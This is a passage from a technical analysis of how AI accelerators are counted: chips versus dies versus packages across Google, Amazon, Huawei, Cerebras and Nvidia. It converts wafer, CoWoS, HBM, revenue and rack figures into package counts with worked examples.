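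Google's description of the 8i pod gives two chip counts. The network connects 1,152 chips, in 36 groups of eight boards with four chips each, but Gupta and Mugazambi say that up to 1,024 are active. If the other 128 are spares, a chip balance should include them, because an inventory of working devices would miss 11% of the hardware in the pod.

With a new product, one Google "chip" may no longer equal one package. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two more versions on 9 November. Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* reported that the 8i Max puts two TPU 8i chips on one package, so each 8i Max is one package, two 8i chips and four compute dies. Google had not said when it would ship the product, and it isn't clear whether an 8i Max will count as one chip or two in future totals. If it counts as two, a buyer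 that switches from the 8i to the 8i Max could double its chip total without receiving more packages.

### Amazon's Trainium chips

Amazon also uses "chip" for a package. Its Trainium2 has two compute dies, and Trainium3 appears to as well. Each chip has eight NeuronCores, the blocks that do the arithmetic, and Amazon's software combines them in pairs by default. A program therefore lists four devices on a two-die Trainium2, or eight if the user turns the pairing off.

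A standard Trainium2 server has 16 chips, but its logs might show 64 or 128 cores, depending on the software setting. The first generation of Trainium had two cores per chip, so someone who applied that ratio to 128 cores would conclude that the server had 64 chips. Amazon also sells larger machines called UltraServers, which have 64 Trainium2 chips or up to 144 Trainium3 chips.

In its results for the fourth quarter of 2025, Amazon reported "1.4 million chips landed" for Trainium2. That is 1.4 million packages, with 2.8 million compute dies and 11.2 million cores. Epoch AI notes that "landed" could mean delivered or already in operation, and that Amazon's description of the chips as fully subscribed suggests the second. An owner's stock includes delivered chips that are not yet in operation, so if Amazon counted only operating chips, its stock was larger than 1.4 million.

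The date the figure refers to is also uncertain. Amazon published it on 5 February 2026, outside the tables of quarterly results, so it probably describes early February rather than the end of December. On the accompanying call the company said "over 1.4M", so the figure is a minimum. It leaves out Trainium1, Trainium3 and Inferentia, Amazon's older line of chips for running models. Analysts' totals for "Amazon AI chips" may include all of them.

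### Huawei's Ascend and the "card"

Huawei's Ascend 910B has one compute die, and its successor, the 910C, has two. Huawei sells the 910C as one chip, or one NPU (neural processing unit), and named its CloudMatrix 384 system for its 384 packages, which contain 768 compute dies. Under Nvidia's March 2025 convention of counting dies, the system would have been called the CloudMatrix 768.

As on Frontier, software lists each die in Huawei's Ascend 910C as a separate device. Deployment guides for Huawei's eight-package 910C server usually list 16 devices with 64 GB each, although each package has 128 GB. A reader who sees "16 Ascend 910C" in such a guide should count eight accelerators.

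Chinese companies and officials often count in "cards" (*ka*). A *wanka* cluster, for example, is a "ten-thousand-card" cluster. The word comes from accelerators that plug into an expansion slot, but people inside and outside China also use it for modules of other shapes. Dash and colleagues call the MI250X a card, and the survey that miscounted Frontier's GPUs counts Intel's Gaudi2 accelerators in cards.

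The word "card" causes little confusion for products with one die. Media reports of the H20, the weakened Hopper GPU that Nvidia made for China, gave its price per card, which is also the price per package and per die. But for the 910C, some writers use "card" to mean the package, and others use it to mean one of the two devices that software lists for each package. A cluster of 10,000 910C "cards" could therefore have 10,000 packages or 5,000. The best default is one package per card, unless the source gives 64 GB per card or 16 cards per server. A cluster that mixes 910Bs and 910Cs needs a separate line for each, even if its owner gives one total.

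Huawei announced the Ascend 950 series in September 2025, with two versions, the 950PR and 950DT, that share a die design and differ mainly in their memory. Its planned Atlas 950 system has 8,192 chips. The shared design doesn't show how many compute dies are in each package, and without evidence we can't assume there are two, as in the 910C. Estimates of Huawei's output are sometimes in dies, because they start from the capacity of Chinese wafer plants, so the number of dies per package will affect any comparison between the two generations.

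### Cerebras: a wafer as one processor

Cerebras makes one large chip from each wafer. TSMC prints the usual repeating pattern, with extra wiring across the gaps where a saw would normally cut, and Cerebras keeps the largest square that fits on the wafer. This chip, the WSE-3, measures 46,225 square millimetres, about 57 times the area of an H100's die. Each CS-3 system contains one WSE-3.

Counting processed wafers, dies, packages or complete systems gives the same number for Cerebras's WSE-3, apart from wafers that fail. Each of these counts treats a WSE-3 as one item, the same as an H100. Counting cores instead makes Cerebras systems look much larger. Condor Galaxy 1, a cluster of 64 systems with the previous processor, has 54 million cores by Cerebras's count, six times as many as TOP500 lists for the entire Frontier supercomputer.

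Estimates from suppliers' data would miss Cerebras entirely, because the WSE-3 needs no interposer and keeps its working memory on the wafer instead of in HBM stacks. A chip balance can still count each WSE-3 as one accelerator, but it has to list Cerebras separately. If it added 1,000 WSE-3s to 1,000 H100s, readers could learn very little about what the owner has from the total of 2,000.

### Partitions and virtual GPUs

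Operators can create logical devices in several ways, only some of which are visible in the count. Partitioning divides the hardware, as on the MI300X or Nvidia's B300. With time-sharing, several programs take turns on the whole GPU. An administrator can set Kubernetes, a widely used cluster manager, to offer each GPU as ten, so that a server with eight GPUs advertises 80. With virtual-GPU software, each customer's virtual machine lists a GPU, but several of those GPUs may be the same package.

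Counts based on unique identifiers can change with a software update. Before version 7.0 of ROCm, AMD's software platform, all partitions of an MI300X shared one unique identifier. Since then, each partition has had its own. An operator counting unique identifiers on the same fully partitioned eight-package server would have found eight before the update and 64 after it.

Bus addresses, which show where a device is attached to the computer, are better for the MI300X because its partitions' addresses differ only in the last digit. They don't solve the problem for the MI250X, whose two dies have separate addresses. The safest identifier is the serial number of the physical package, which AMD calls the "socket". AMD's management software can list the sockets with their serial numbers.

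Customers of a cloud provider often can't tell whether a listed GPU is a whole package or part of one. Inside a virtual machine, AMD's tools do not show how the host has partitioned the GPU, because the provider's software hides that information for security. A customer with eight listed GPUs might be renting eight packages or one. Adding up customers' reports could therefore count the same package many times, and the error would be largest for cheap, small rentals, where providers have the most reason to divide a GPU.

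Software can also undercount devices. An administrator can give a program access to only some of a server's devices, and a list made from inside that program will omit the rest. Devices that are broken, switched off or in storage won't appear either. A software inventory shows which devices a user could reach at one moment, so it is useful for scheduling jobs but a weak basis for counting the devices an owner has.

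### Conversion table and a rule for inventories

The device column gives what common software lists by default, followed by other settings.

| Maker | Product | Compute dies per package | Logical devices per package | Maker's unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | B200, B300 | 2 | 1; up to 7 | GPU: package in product names, die in some sales totals |
| AMD | MI250X | 2 | 2 | Package; operators often call each die a GPU |
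| AMD | MI300X | 8 | 1; 2, 4 or 8 | GPU: package |
| AMD | MI300A | 6 | 1; 2, 3 or 6 | Package, including CPU dies |
| Google | TPU v5p | 1 | 1 | Chip: package |
| Google | Ironwood | 2 | 2 | Chip: package |
| Google | TPU 8i | 2 | Probably 2 | Chip: package |
| Google | TPU 8i Max | 4 | Not announced | Unclear: one chip or two |
| Amazon | Trainium2 | 2 | 4; 8 | Chip: package |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | Probably 2 | Probably 4; 8 | Chip: package |
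| Huawei | Ascend 910B | 1 | 1 | Chip, NPU or card: package |
| Huawei | Ascend 910C | 2 | 2 | Chip or NPU: package; "card" varies |
| Huawei | Ascend 950 series | No safe default | No safe default | Chip |
| Cerebras | WSE-3 | 1 (most of a wafer) | 1 | Wafer-scale processor or system |

A reader can check an operator's inventory by multiplying the number of servers by the packages per server in the exact product's hardware specification, then comparing the result with the listed number of GPUs. If the two disagree, the memory per device can help explain why. A device with half the package's memory is usually a die or a partition. A device with all of it may still be a time-shared copy, so the final count should be based on serial numbers. If the record has only a device count from a rented virtual machine, that count should be entered as logical devices and left out of the accelerator total.

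## Converting wafers, packaging capacity and memory into accelerators

Unlike software inventories, which start from finished accelerators, production estimates start from the inputs: wafers of compute dies, CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory. To convert suppliers' figures for these inputs into a number of packages, an analyst has to know how much of each input one package uses and how much factories lose during production.

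Before losses, making 1 million Nvidia B300 packages takes 2 million good compute dies and 8 million HBM stacks. Each stack has 12 memory dies, for a total of 96 million, which hold 288 million gigabytes, or 2.304 billion gigabits.

### Logic wafers

The industry calls circuits that compute, as opposed to circuits that store data, "logic", so a wafer of compute dies is a logic wafer. The conversion is:

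Logic wafers = packages × dies per package ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Die yield is the share of dies on a wafer that are usable. Packaging yield is the share of assembled packages that pass their tests. It belongs in the formula because the compute dies in a failed package are lost too.

Dividing the wafer's area by the die's area gives too many dies per wafer, because the rectangles around the edge are incomplete. A common approximation subtracts an allowance for them:

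Dies per wafer ≈ πr² ÷ A − 2πr ÷ √(2A)

Here r is the usable radius of the wafer and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 mm of a 300 mm wafer is unusable, which leaves a radius of 147 mm. For an 800 mm² Blackwell die, the formula gives 84.9 − 23.1, or about 62 dies. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) lists 72 for the H100, which is probably too high, since the H100's die is slightly larger than 800 mm².

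Epoch AI used a die yield of 40% to 70% in its cost estimate for the B200, with 60% as the most likely value. The yield should count all usable dies, including those with some defects. Nvidia's designs have many small computing units, and Patel and colleagues explain that the company switches off the faulty ones and still sells the die. A yield calculated only from defect density would therefore be too low.

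Packaging yield can also be given per part or per package. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) assumes a 99% yield for each part attached. A B300 has ten parts on its interposer, two compute dies and eight HBM stacks, so 99% per part means only about 90% per package. Using 99% as the package yield in the formula would underestimate the losses about tenfold. The best current yields for whole packages may reach 99%, though. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed Taiwanese press reports in August 2026 that TSMC's largest CoWoS packages in volume production had yields above 98%.

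With 62 dies per wafer, a die yield of 60% and a packaging yield of 90%, the million B300s need about 60,000 logic wafers. Each wafer gives 37 usable dies, and TSMC has to assemble 1.11 million packages, containing 2.22 million dies, to get 1 million that work. With 72 dies per wafer, the total would be about 51,000 wafers.

Epoch AI's component model, which estimates how much of the world's chip inputs the big AI chip designers use, has a shorter version of the formula:

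Logic wafers = units ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Epoch AI includes the number of dies per package in "dies per wafer" rather than in a separate term. Its methodology says "dies per wafer" depends on both the die's size and the "chiplet count per GPU" (a chiplet is one of several dies that share a package). For Blackwell, the term has to be the number of pairs of dies on a wafer, about 31, not the number of dies, about 62. Taking the name literally and entering 62 gives 30,000 wafers for the million B300s, half the correct answer.

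The same label can cause the opposite error. Someone who finds a value of 31 for Blackwell, takes it for the physical number of dies and then multiplies by two dies per package will get 120,000 wafers. Epoch AI's cost calculation, described on the same page, lists dies per wafer and chiplets per GPU as separate inputs, so "dies per wafer" may not mean the same thing in both places. The value for a two-die product shows which meaning applies, since it will be about 60 if it counts dies and about 30 if it counts pairs. An H100 can't be used for this check because it has one die per package, so both readings give the same answer.

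Treating a plant's total output as AI output is the most common mistake with logic wafers. By Epoch AI's median estimates, TSMC shipped about 3.4 million wafers of its 3 nm and 5 nm generations in 2025. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity for their accelerators, and Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four together. Process names can also cause confusion, because Nvidia describes Blackwell's process as 4NP but TSMC reports no separate 4 nm category. Epoch AI counts those wafers with the 5 nm family.

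Even a figure for Nvidia's wafers alone would include wafers for chips other than GPUs. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) reported in *AI Capacity Constraints* that Nvidia had ordered large numbers of wafers for both H100s and NVSwitches, the chips that connect GPUs, well before it could package them. Rubin adds input/output dies, which need to be calculated separately because they differ in size from the compute dies.

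### CoWoS wafers

For packaging, the wafers are interposer wafers, and the conversion, which Epoch AI also uses, is:

CoWoS wafers = packages ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

The number of dies per package does not appear because one interposer normally carries all of a package's dies. One exception would have been the original four-die Rubin Ultra, which Patel and colleagues expected to have two interposers on one substrate. A wafer with room for 12 interposers would then have made only six packages.

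The number of packages per wafer depends on the area of the interposer, and neither TSMC nor Nvidia publishes it. Epoch AI estimates the number by laying out each product's compute dies and HBM stacks, at 11 mm by 11 mm per stack, and calculating how many of the resulting interposers fit on a wafer. A simplified version of this method gives usable estimates for Nvidia's products.

Hopper's 814 mm² die and six memory positions total 1,540 mm². All six positions count towards the area, even on the H100, which leaves one unused. According to Patel and colleagues, a dummy piece of silicon fills that position to support the package. Blackwell's two dies and eight memory stacks cover at least 2,570 mm². TechInsights took one apart and confirmed those counts in *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025). The interposer needs some space around the dies and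 stacks, so its actual area is larger, perhaps up to 2,900 mm², the 3.5 exposure fields of CoWoS-L.

The size of Rubin's interposer is less certain. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expected it to span about four exposure fields, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia's unannounced R100 AI GPUs reportedly coming in late 2025*, but Nvidia had not yet settled the design. Four fields would cover about 3,300 mm², based on the roughly 830 mm² per field that chippub attributes to TSMC.

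The counts in the table assume square interposers arranged in straight rows and columns inside the 147 mm radius. Real interposers are not exactly square, so each count could be off by one or two.

| Product | Interposer area | Packages per CoWoS wafer | Compute dies per CoWoS wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,540 to 1,690 mm² | 29 to 32 | 29 to 32 |
| Blackwell | 2,570 to 2,900 mm² | 16 | 32 |
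| Rubin | About 3,300 mm² | 12 or 13 | 24 to 26 |
| Google TPUs, 2026 mix | Not published | About 15 | Depends on the mix |

The TPU figure comes from an analyst's forecast, so unlike the others it already allows for losses. Deep News' *JPMorgan Raises TPU Forecast Again on CoWoS Capacity Support* (2026) reports that the bank forecast 3.7 million TPUs in 2026 and 248,000 CoWoS wafers for Broadcom and MediaTek, which help Google make them. That is 14.9 TPUs per wafer. The true number is probably higher, because Broadcom also makes chips for other customers. Epoch AI thinks this may be why JPMorgan's 2025 estimate of 96,000 wafers for Broadcom was higher than Epoch's estimate of 81,000 for TPUs.

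From Hopper to Blackwell, the number of packages per CoWoS wafer fell by about half, while the number of compute dies per wafer hardly changed. An analyst who still applies the Hopper figure of about 30 GPUs per wafer to Blackwell will be counting dies, and will probably call them accelerators. The result would agree with Nvidia's 2025 sales totals, because those count dies too.

Nvidia moved from Hopper to Blackwell while it was expanding its use of CoWoS. Hopper uses CoWoS-S, the standard version, and Blackwell mostly uses CoWoS-L. Huang said that Nvidia would convert CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L and that this was "not about reducing capacity", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*. That was true of capacity measured in wafers, but each wafer that moved from Hopper to Blackwell made about half as many packages.

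### Why wafers per month need a product mix

JPMorgan forecast 700,000 CoWoS wafers for Nvidia in 2026. Before losses, they would make 11.2 million packages if all were Blackwell, at 16 per wafer, or 8.4 million if all were Rubin, at 12 per wafer. Deep News reports that Rubin was running one to two months late because of its memory. The bank therefore lowered its forecast for Rubin shipments and raised its forecast for GB300 shipments, but kept the total at 700,000 wafers. Every 100,000 wafers that move from Rubin to the GB300 add about 400,000 packages.

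Some CoWoS wafers are used for chips other than accelerators. JPMorgan expected Nvidia's Vera CPU to use a version of CoWoS, and AMD's Venice CPU and Broadcom's networking chips to use packaging capacity at other companies. A GPU count that assumes a company's whole CoWoS allocation goes to GPUs is therefore a maximum.

When a forecast gives both wafers and chips, the number of chips per wafer can show what "chips" means. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reports that Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to use about 510,000 TSMC wafers in 2026 and to ship 5.4 million chips, 2.4 million of them Rubin. That is 10.6 chips per wafer. If the chips are packages and the other 3 million are Blackwell, the estimates in the table imply that Nvidia would need about 430,000 wafers at a 90% packaging yield. CPUs and packages that ship the following year could account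 for the other 80,000. Morgan Stanley was almost certainly counting packages, because if the 5.4 million were dies, Nvidia would get only 5.3 packages from each wafer, less than half of what should fit even for Rubin.

Analysts usually quote capacity as the monthly rate at the end of a year, which is well above the year's average when capacity is growing fast. Epoch AI's sources put TSMC's capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Multiplying the middle of the later range by 12 gives 840,000 wafers for 2025. Epoch AI instead draws a straight line between the year-end figures and adds up the months, which gives roughly 640,000. The difference of about 200,000 wafers is enough for 3.2 million Blackwell packages.

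Capacity totals also differ in which companies they cover. DIGITIMES projected 1.313 million wafers of "CoWoS and CoWoS-like" capacity for 2026, with TSMC reaching 88,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. Twelve months at that rate would be 1.056 million wafers, so the 1.313 million must include capacity at TSMC's competitors and partners. TrendForce (2026) cites an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month for TSMC in 2026, plus 50,000 to 60,000 from partners.

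JPMorgan had estimated the partners' "effective Chip-on-Wafer capacity" at only 12,000 to 15,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. That covers only the first stage of CoWoS, in which dies are attached to the interposer wafer. In the second stage, the wafer is cut and the pieces are mounted on substrates, which a company can do without any capacity for the first. JPMorgan expected TSMC to do the first stage for all of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027 and ASE, a Taiwanese packaging company, to do the second. If the higher estimate for partners includes second-stage capacity, adding it to TSMC's would count the same packages twice. That may explain part of the gap, although the two estimates were made five months apart and expansion plans may have changed in between.

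At 16 packages per wafer and a 90% yield, the million B300s need about 69,000 CoWoS wafers, about a month of TSMC's entire capacity at the end of 2025. That is close to the 60,000 logic wafers they need, so readers can't tell from the size of a figure labeled only "wafers" which kind it refers to. The two counts just happen to be close for the B300. With the same yields and 30 packages per wafer, a million H100s would need about 30,000 logic wafers and 37,000 CoWoS wafers.

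Wafer capacity will become an even less reliable guide to the number of accelerators as packages grow. TSMC plans to produce a package of 14 exposure fields in 2028, with about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks, according to TrendForce. Only two or three of these packages would fit on a 300 mm wafer. TSMC could therefore double its wafer capacity and still make fewer packages than it does today, though each would contain far more silicon.

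### Memory: dollars, bits, bytes and stacks

Memory has the most units, though the physical conversion is simple:

HBM stacks = packages × stacks per package ÷ packaging yield

Gigabytes = stacks × layers per stack × gigabits per layer ÷ 8

The division by eight converts gigabits (Gb) to gigabytes (GB), since a byte is eight bits. The memory industry normally uses bits for single dies and bytes for finished products. One memory die in a B300 holds 24 gigabits, or 3 gigabytes, so a stack of 12 dies holds 36 gigabytes and a package of eight stacks holds 288 gigabytes.

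Gigabits and gigabytes are unusually easy to confuse with the B300, because one stack holds 288 gigabits and one package holds 288 gigabytes. The numbers match because a package has eight stacks and a byte has eight bits. Anyone who copies "288 Gb" as "288 GB" counts each stack as a package and overstates the number of accelerators by a factor of eight. Specialists also confuse the units. Patel and colleagues wrote that Rubin's memory has the same "24 GB layer density" as Blackwell Ultra's, when they must have meant gigabits. With 24 gigabytes in each layer, a Rubin package would have 2,304 gigabytes, not the 288 they give in the same sentence.

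A count of memory dies can also include the base die in each stack, which sits under the memory layers and controls them but stores no data. Patel and colleagues described it in 2023 as the extra die in "12+1". The million B300s have 96 million memory dies, or 104 million if the supplier counts base dies.

The memory makers mostly report HBM by value. According to Epoch AI, SK Hynix said that HBM made up about 30% of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth (DRAM is the broader class of memory that includes HBM). Micron reported HBM revenue of more than $1 billion in its second fiscal quarter of 2025 and nearly $2 billion in its fourth. It estimated the whole market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. TrendForce also breaks down HBM buyers by value, with Nvidia at 68% for 2025.

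To convert spending on memory into a number of accelerators, an analyst needs the price per gigabyte and the memory capacity of each product. For the B200, Epoch AI used $14 to $17 per gigabyte of HBM3E, the generation of memory that the B300 also uses. At those prices, the memory in 1 million B300s would cost between $4.0 billion and $4.9 billion before losses. Prices can change by more than a factor of two, so applying an old price to a new product can mislead. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* describes Morgan Stanley's estimate of the cost of a Rubin rack, in which memory, including the CPUs' ordinary memory, had become the second-largest cost after the GPUs.

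The best-known figure for Samsung is SemiAnalysis's estimate that it exported about 7 million memory stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before US export controls took effect. A stack's capacity depends on its generation and number of layers. Epoch AI assumed 16 gigabytes per stack, because Huawei's Ascend 910B has 64 gigabytes in four stacks. That makes 112 million gigabytes, worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion at Epoch AI's assumed price of $12 to $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives about $1.4 billion. With 24-gigabyte stacks, the same shipment would have been 168 million gigabytes.

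At four stacks each, 7 million stacks would be enough for 1.75 million Ascend 910Bs. The two-die Ascend 910C has twice as much memory, so if it uses the same stacks, the stockpile would be enough for only 875,000. The number of compute dies is 1.75 million in both cases. Anyone estimating Huawei's output from this stockpile therefore has to specify whether they are counting packages or dies, and should treat the result as a maximum, since the buyers may have used some of the memory in other products or left it unused.

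### Did memory "per GPU" change its meaning?

Analysts appear to have kept reporting memory per package after Nvidia changed what it meant by "GPU" in March 2025. Patel and colleagues, writing in the same week as Huang's announcement, gave the B300's capacity as 288 gigabytes "per package" and used the same basis for Rubin. A later SemiAnalysis article describes memory "per GPU" rising from 80 gigabytes in the H100 to 288 in the GB300, which again means packages. In Wccftech's account of the Rubin rack, each GPU has 288 gigabytes and the rack has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, which makes 72 GPUs. Nvidia's naming couldn't affect SK Hynix's revenue shares or Micron's dollar figures, which don't include a GPU count.

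The choice of unit still affects how fast memory appears to have grown. From the H100 to the B300, memory increased by a factor of 3.6 per package but only 1.8 per compute die, from 80 gigabytes to 144. The larger ratio is appropriate for forecasting HBM demand from a number of packages. Applying it to a forecast in dies, such as Huang's 20 million, would double the estimated demand.

A figure of 144 gigabytes per GPU, half the memory of a B300, would suggest that the writer is counting dies. This is easy to miss in a table of rounded numbers because the H200, which has one die, has 141 gigabytes.

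### The same million counted as dies

Suppose a supplier reports 1 million B300 GPUs, meaning packages, but a reader takes them for dies. At two dies per package, the reader counts only 500,000 packages. The wafers, packaging capacity and memory calculated from that count will all be half the correct amounts. Because these figures are consistent with each other, the reader can find the mistake only by comparing them with independent records of what the factories used.

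| Input | Needed for 1 million packages | Expected if the million are dies | Does a comparison reveal the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, with losses | 60,000 | 30,000 | Probably not |
| CoWoS wafers, with losses | 69,000 | 35,000 | Yes, if all of them were for the B300 |
| HBM stacks, before losses | 8 million | 4 million | Yes |
| Memory dies, before losses | 96 million | 48 million | Yes, if the number of layers is known |
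| Gigabytes of HBM, before losses | 288 million | 144 million | Yes, if the product is known |
| HBM revenue, before losses | $4.0 to $4.9 billion | $2.0 to $2.5 billion | Only with a current price |

The number of memory stacks is the best check on a package count. Eight million stacks for 500,000 packages would be 16 per package, but a B300 has room for only eight. Failed packages could explain the difference only if half of all packages failed.

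CoWoS wafers are nearly as good. The reader would find that 69,000 wafers had made only 500,000 packages, or about seven per wafer where 16 should fit. That 45% yield is well below the 65% that Epoch AI assumed as its worst case for the B200. But seven per wafer would not look strange if some of the wafers might have been for a larger product or for CPUs.

Checking the count against logic wafers would probably not reveal the mistake. If 60,000 wafers had produced only 1 million packaged dies, about 27% of the dies on them would have ended up in working packages. That is just above the 26% implied by Epoch AI's lowest values for the B200, a die yield of 40% and a packaging yield of 65%. A reader with no better information would conclude that production was going badly, when the count was wrong. Epoch AI's highest values imply about 67%, so the uncertainty in yield alone spans a factor of more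 than two and a half.

### Checking Nvidia's totals against supply

Epoch AI's component model allows the same comparison for the whole industry, but works in the opposite direction to the conversions above. It starts with estimates of how many chips each designer sold and shifts them back in time, by about ten weeks for logic wafers and eight weeks for packaging and memory. It then adds chips that the designers had made but not sold, converts the total to wafers and dollars of HBM, and divides by the world's supply. The "chips" are packages, since the model assigns 288 gigabytes of HBM to a B300.

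Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, but only 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity. An earlier version of the estimate put the shares at more than 90% for packaging and about 12% for logic, using a 16-week lag for logic wafers, so anyone who quotes these shares should say which version they used.

The model isn't independent evidence of how many accelerators Nvidia made, because its chip numbers come from sales and its number of packages per wafer is an estimate. But supply limits how many Nvidia could have made. Huang said Nvidia had shipped 6 million "Blackwells" by October 2025, which probably meant 6 million dies in 3 million packages. If Epoch AI had mistaken Blackwell dies for packages, its totals would have been at least 3 million packages too high. Those extra packages would have needed at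 least 187,000 CoWoS wafers and more than $8 billion of HBM, but the model has only about 84,000 wafers and about $3.5 billion of HBM left over for the year. The error would have been hard to notice in logic wafers, where it would have raised the four designers' share from about 10% to about 15%.

The same limit helps to settle whether Huang was counting dies or packages. Six million Blackwell packages would have taken at least 375,000 CoWoS wafers, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 in 2025 for all its products. Nvidia made some of its Blackwells in late 2024, but it was still producing Hopper in large numbers, including about 700,000 H200s that Reuters reported were in stock at the end of 2025. Three million packages fit within that supply and 6 million almost certainly do not, so Huang's figure should be counted as dies in a chip balance.

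## Converting revenue, racks, licences and customs entries into accelerators

Records made after packaging use different units from earlier production records, which count wafers and memory stacks. Nvidia reports revenue in dollars, analysts who follow the server assemblers report racks, governments that limit exports record the chips they license, and customs offices record goods by number or weight. To convert any of these to packages, a reader has to know which unit the record uses and which goods it leaves out.

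### From revenue to packages

The basic conversion is:

Units = revenue ÷ average price

Dividing revenue by a price gives a count of whatever unit the price is for, such as packages or superchips. The price also has to cover the same goods as the revenue, so if the revenue includes network switches, the price must too.

Epoch AI applies a longer version to Nvidia, one quarter and one product at a time:

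Packages = compute revenue × hardware share × product's share ÷ revenue per package

Nvidia splits its data-centre revenue into Compute and Networking, and Epoch AI's model starts from Compute. Some Compute revenue comes from software and cloud services, so Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% comes from hardware. It then divides the hardware revenue among products, mostly using what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls.

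NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), which covers the quarter that ended in October 2025, gives enough detail for a worked example. Finance chief Colette Kress reported data-centre revenue of $51 billion, including $8.2 billion from networking. Hopper brought in about $2 billion, and the GB300 made up about two-thirds of Blackwell revenue. The calculation below assumes that 3% of compute revenue was software and cloud services, and uses prices from the middle of Epoch AI's ranges.

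| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Data-centre revenue | $51.0 billion |
| Subtract networking | $42.8 billion |
| Subtract 3% for software and cloud | $41.5 billion |
| Subtract Hopper | $39.5 billion |
| Two-thirds GB300, at $43,000 per package | About 610,000 packages |
| One-third GB200, at $37,000 per package | About 360,000 packages |

The total is about 970,000 Blackwell packages, or 850,000 to 1.09 million across the price ranges. Dividing the whole $51 billion by the same average price would give 1.25 million, which is 29% too many.

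Confusing financial years with calendar years can also cause mistakes. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its "fiscal 2025" is mostly calendar 2024. Epoch AI therefore spreads its results across calendar quarters.

### Which price to use

The price ranges in Epoch AI's model are all per package, though they include some revenue from other server parts.

| Product | Period | Price range per package |
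|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022 to 2023 | $10,000 to $15,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000 to $35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000 to $30,000 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000 to $15,000 |
| GB200 | From late 2024 | $33,000 to $42,000 |
| GB300 | From mid-2025 | $38,000 to $49,000 |

The product mix matters when converting revenue into a number of GPUs. Reuters reported that analysts thought Nvidia had sold about 1 million H20s in 2024 for more than $12 billion. Dividing $12 billion by Epoch AI's average H100 price for that year, about $28,000, would give only about 430,000 GPUs.

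The server premium, the extra amount a buyer pays for a complete server instead of its GPUs alone, is the hardest part of the price to estimate. By one estimate, an eight-GPU H100 server sold for about 38% more than its GPUs. Nvidia collects that premium only on servers it sells itself, which made up about 20% of its data-centre revenue according to a 2023 article. Other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, assembled or sold the rest. Epoch AI therefore thinks that server parts other than GPUs made up less than 10% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

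Most Blackwell buyers choose the NVL72 rack, so the best price evidence is for racks. Estimates for a GB200 rack run from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per package. Nvidia's compute revenue per package is lower, because part of the rack price counts as networking revenue and other suppliers provide some of the components. Epoch AI estimates that networking makes up at most about 18% of the price, which was networking's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at the time.

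The GB300 costs more than the GB200 mainly because it has roughly 100 GB more memory per package. The extra memory would cost Nvidia about $1,500 at $15 per gigabyte. With Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, that adds about $6,000 to the selling price.

### Does a GPU cost $25,000 or $50,000?

In October 2025, Huang put Hopper's lifetime sales outside China at 4 million GPUs and $100 billion. That averages $25,000 per GPU, whether a GPU means a die or a package. Both figures look rounded. If the true values were between 3.5 million and 4.5 million GPUs and between $95 billion and $105 billion, the average could be from $21,000 to $30,000.

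Huang forecast $500 billion for 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, counting each die as a GPU. With two dies per package, that is $50,000 per package, double Nvidia's earlier price, although the price per die stayed at about $25,000.

Dividing $500 billion by $25,000 per Blackwell package gives 20 million packages, twice the correct number. The mistake is easy to miss because 20 million is also the number on Nvidia's slide. But $25,000 is too low for a package, since the lowest price in Epoch AI's range for a GB200 package is $33,000.

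The $50,000 is too high as a price for the GPU alone, because the $500 billion includes networking. Networking was 16% of data-centre revenue in the October quarter, and subtracting that share leaves $42,000 per package, which is within Epoch AI's range for the GB300.

Huang seemed to say that the $500 billion would come in over the next five quarters. According to Zuhair, in *NVIDIA’s CEO “Misspoke” About $500 Billion Revenue From Blackwell + Rubin*, Nvidia later clarified that the total covered all shipments in 2025 and 2026, including networking products, and that about 30% had already shipped. Kress confirmed the period on the November earnings call.

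The 30% fits the GPU counts, because 6 million is 30% of 20 million, and it implies that about $350 billion was still to come. Zuhair instead gives $100 billion shipped and $307 billion remaining, which don't add up to $500 billion. Ben Reitzes of Melius Research, quoted by Sun (2025), estimated orders for the next five quarters at more than $340 billion, which is closer to the $350 billion.

The total also excluded sales to China, and Fortune (2025) reported that Kress said in December it did not include the next part of Nvidia's agreement with OpenAI. Adding a separate estimate of Chinese sales would therefore be reasonable, but adding one for networking would count the same revenue twice.

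### Converting racks

Multiplying the number of racks by the number of packages in each gives the number of accelerators. A rack's name usually includes the number of packages, but some systems fill two cabinets, so that number may cover both.

| System | Cabinets | GPU packages | CPUs | NVL72-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 1 | 72 | 36 | 1 |
| GB200 NVL36 | 1 | 36 | 18 | 0.5 |
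| GB200 NVL36x2 | 2 | 72 | 36 | 1 |
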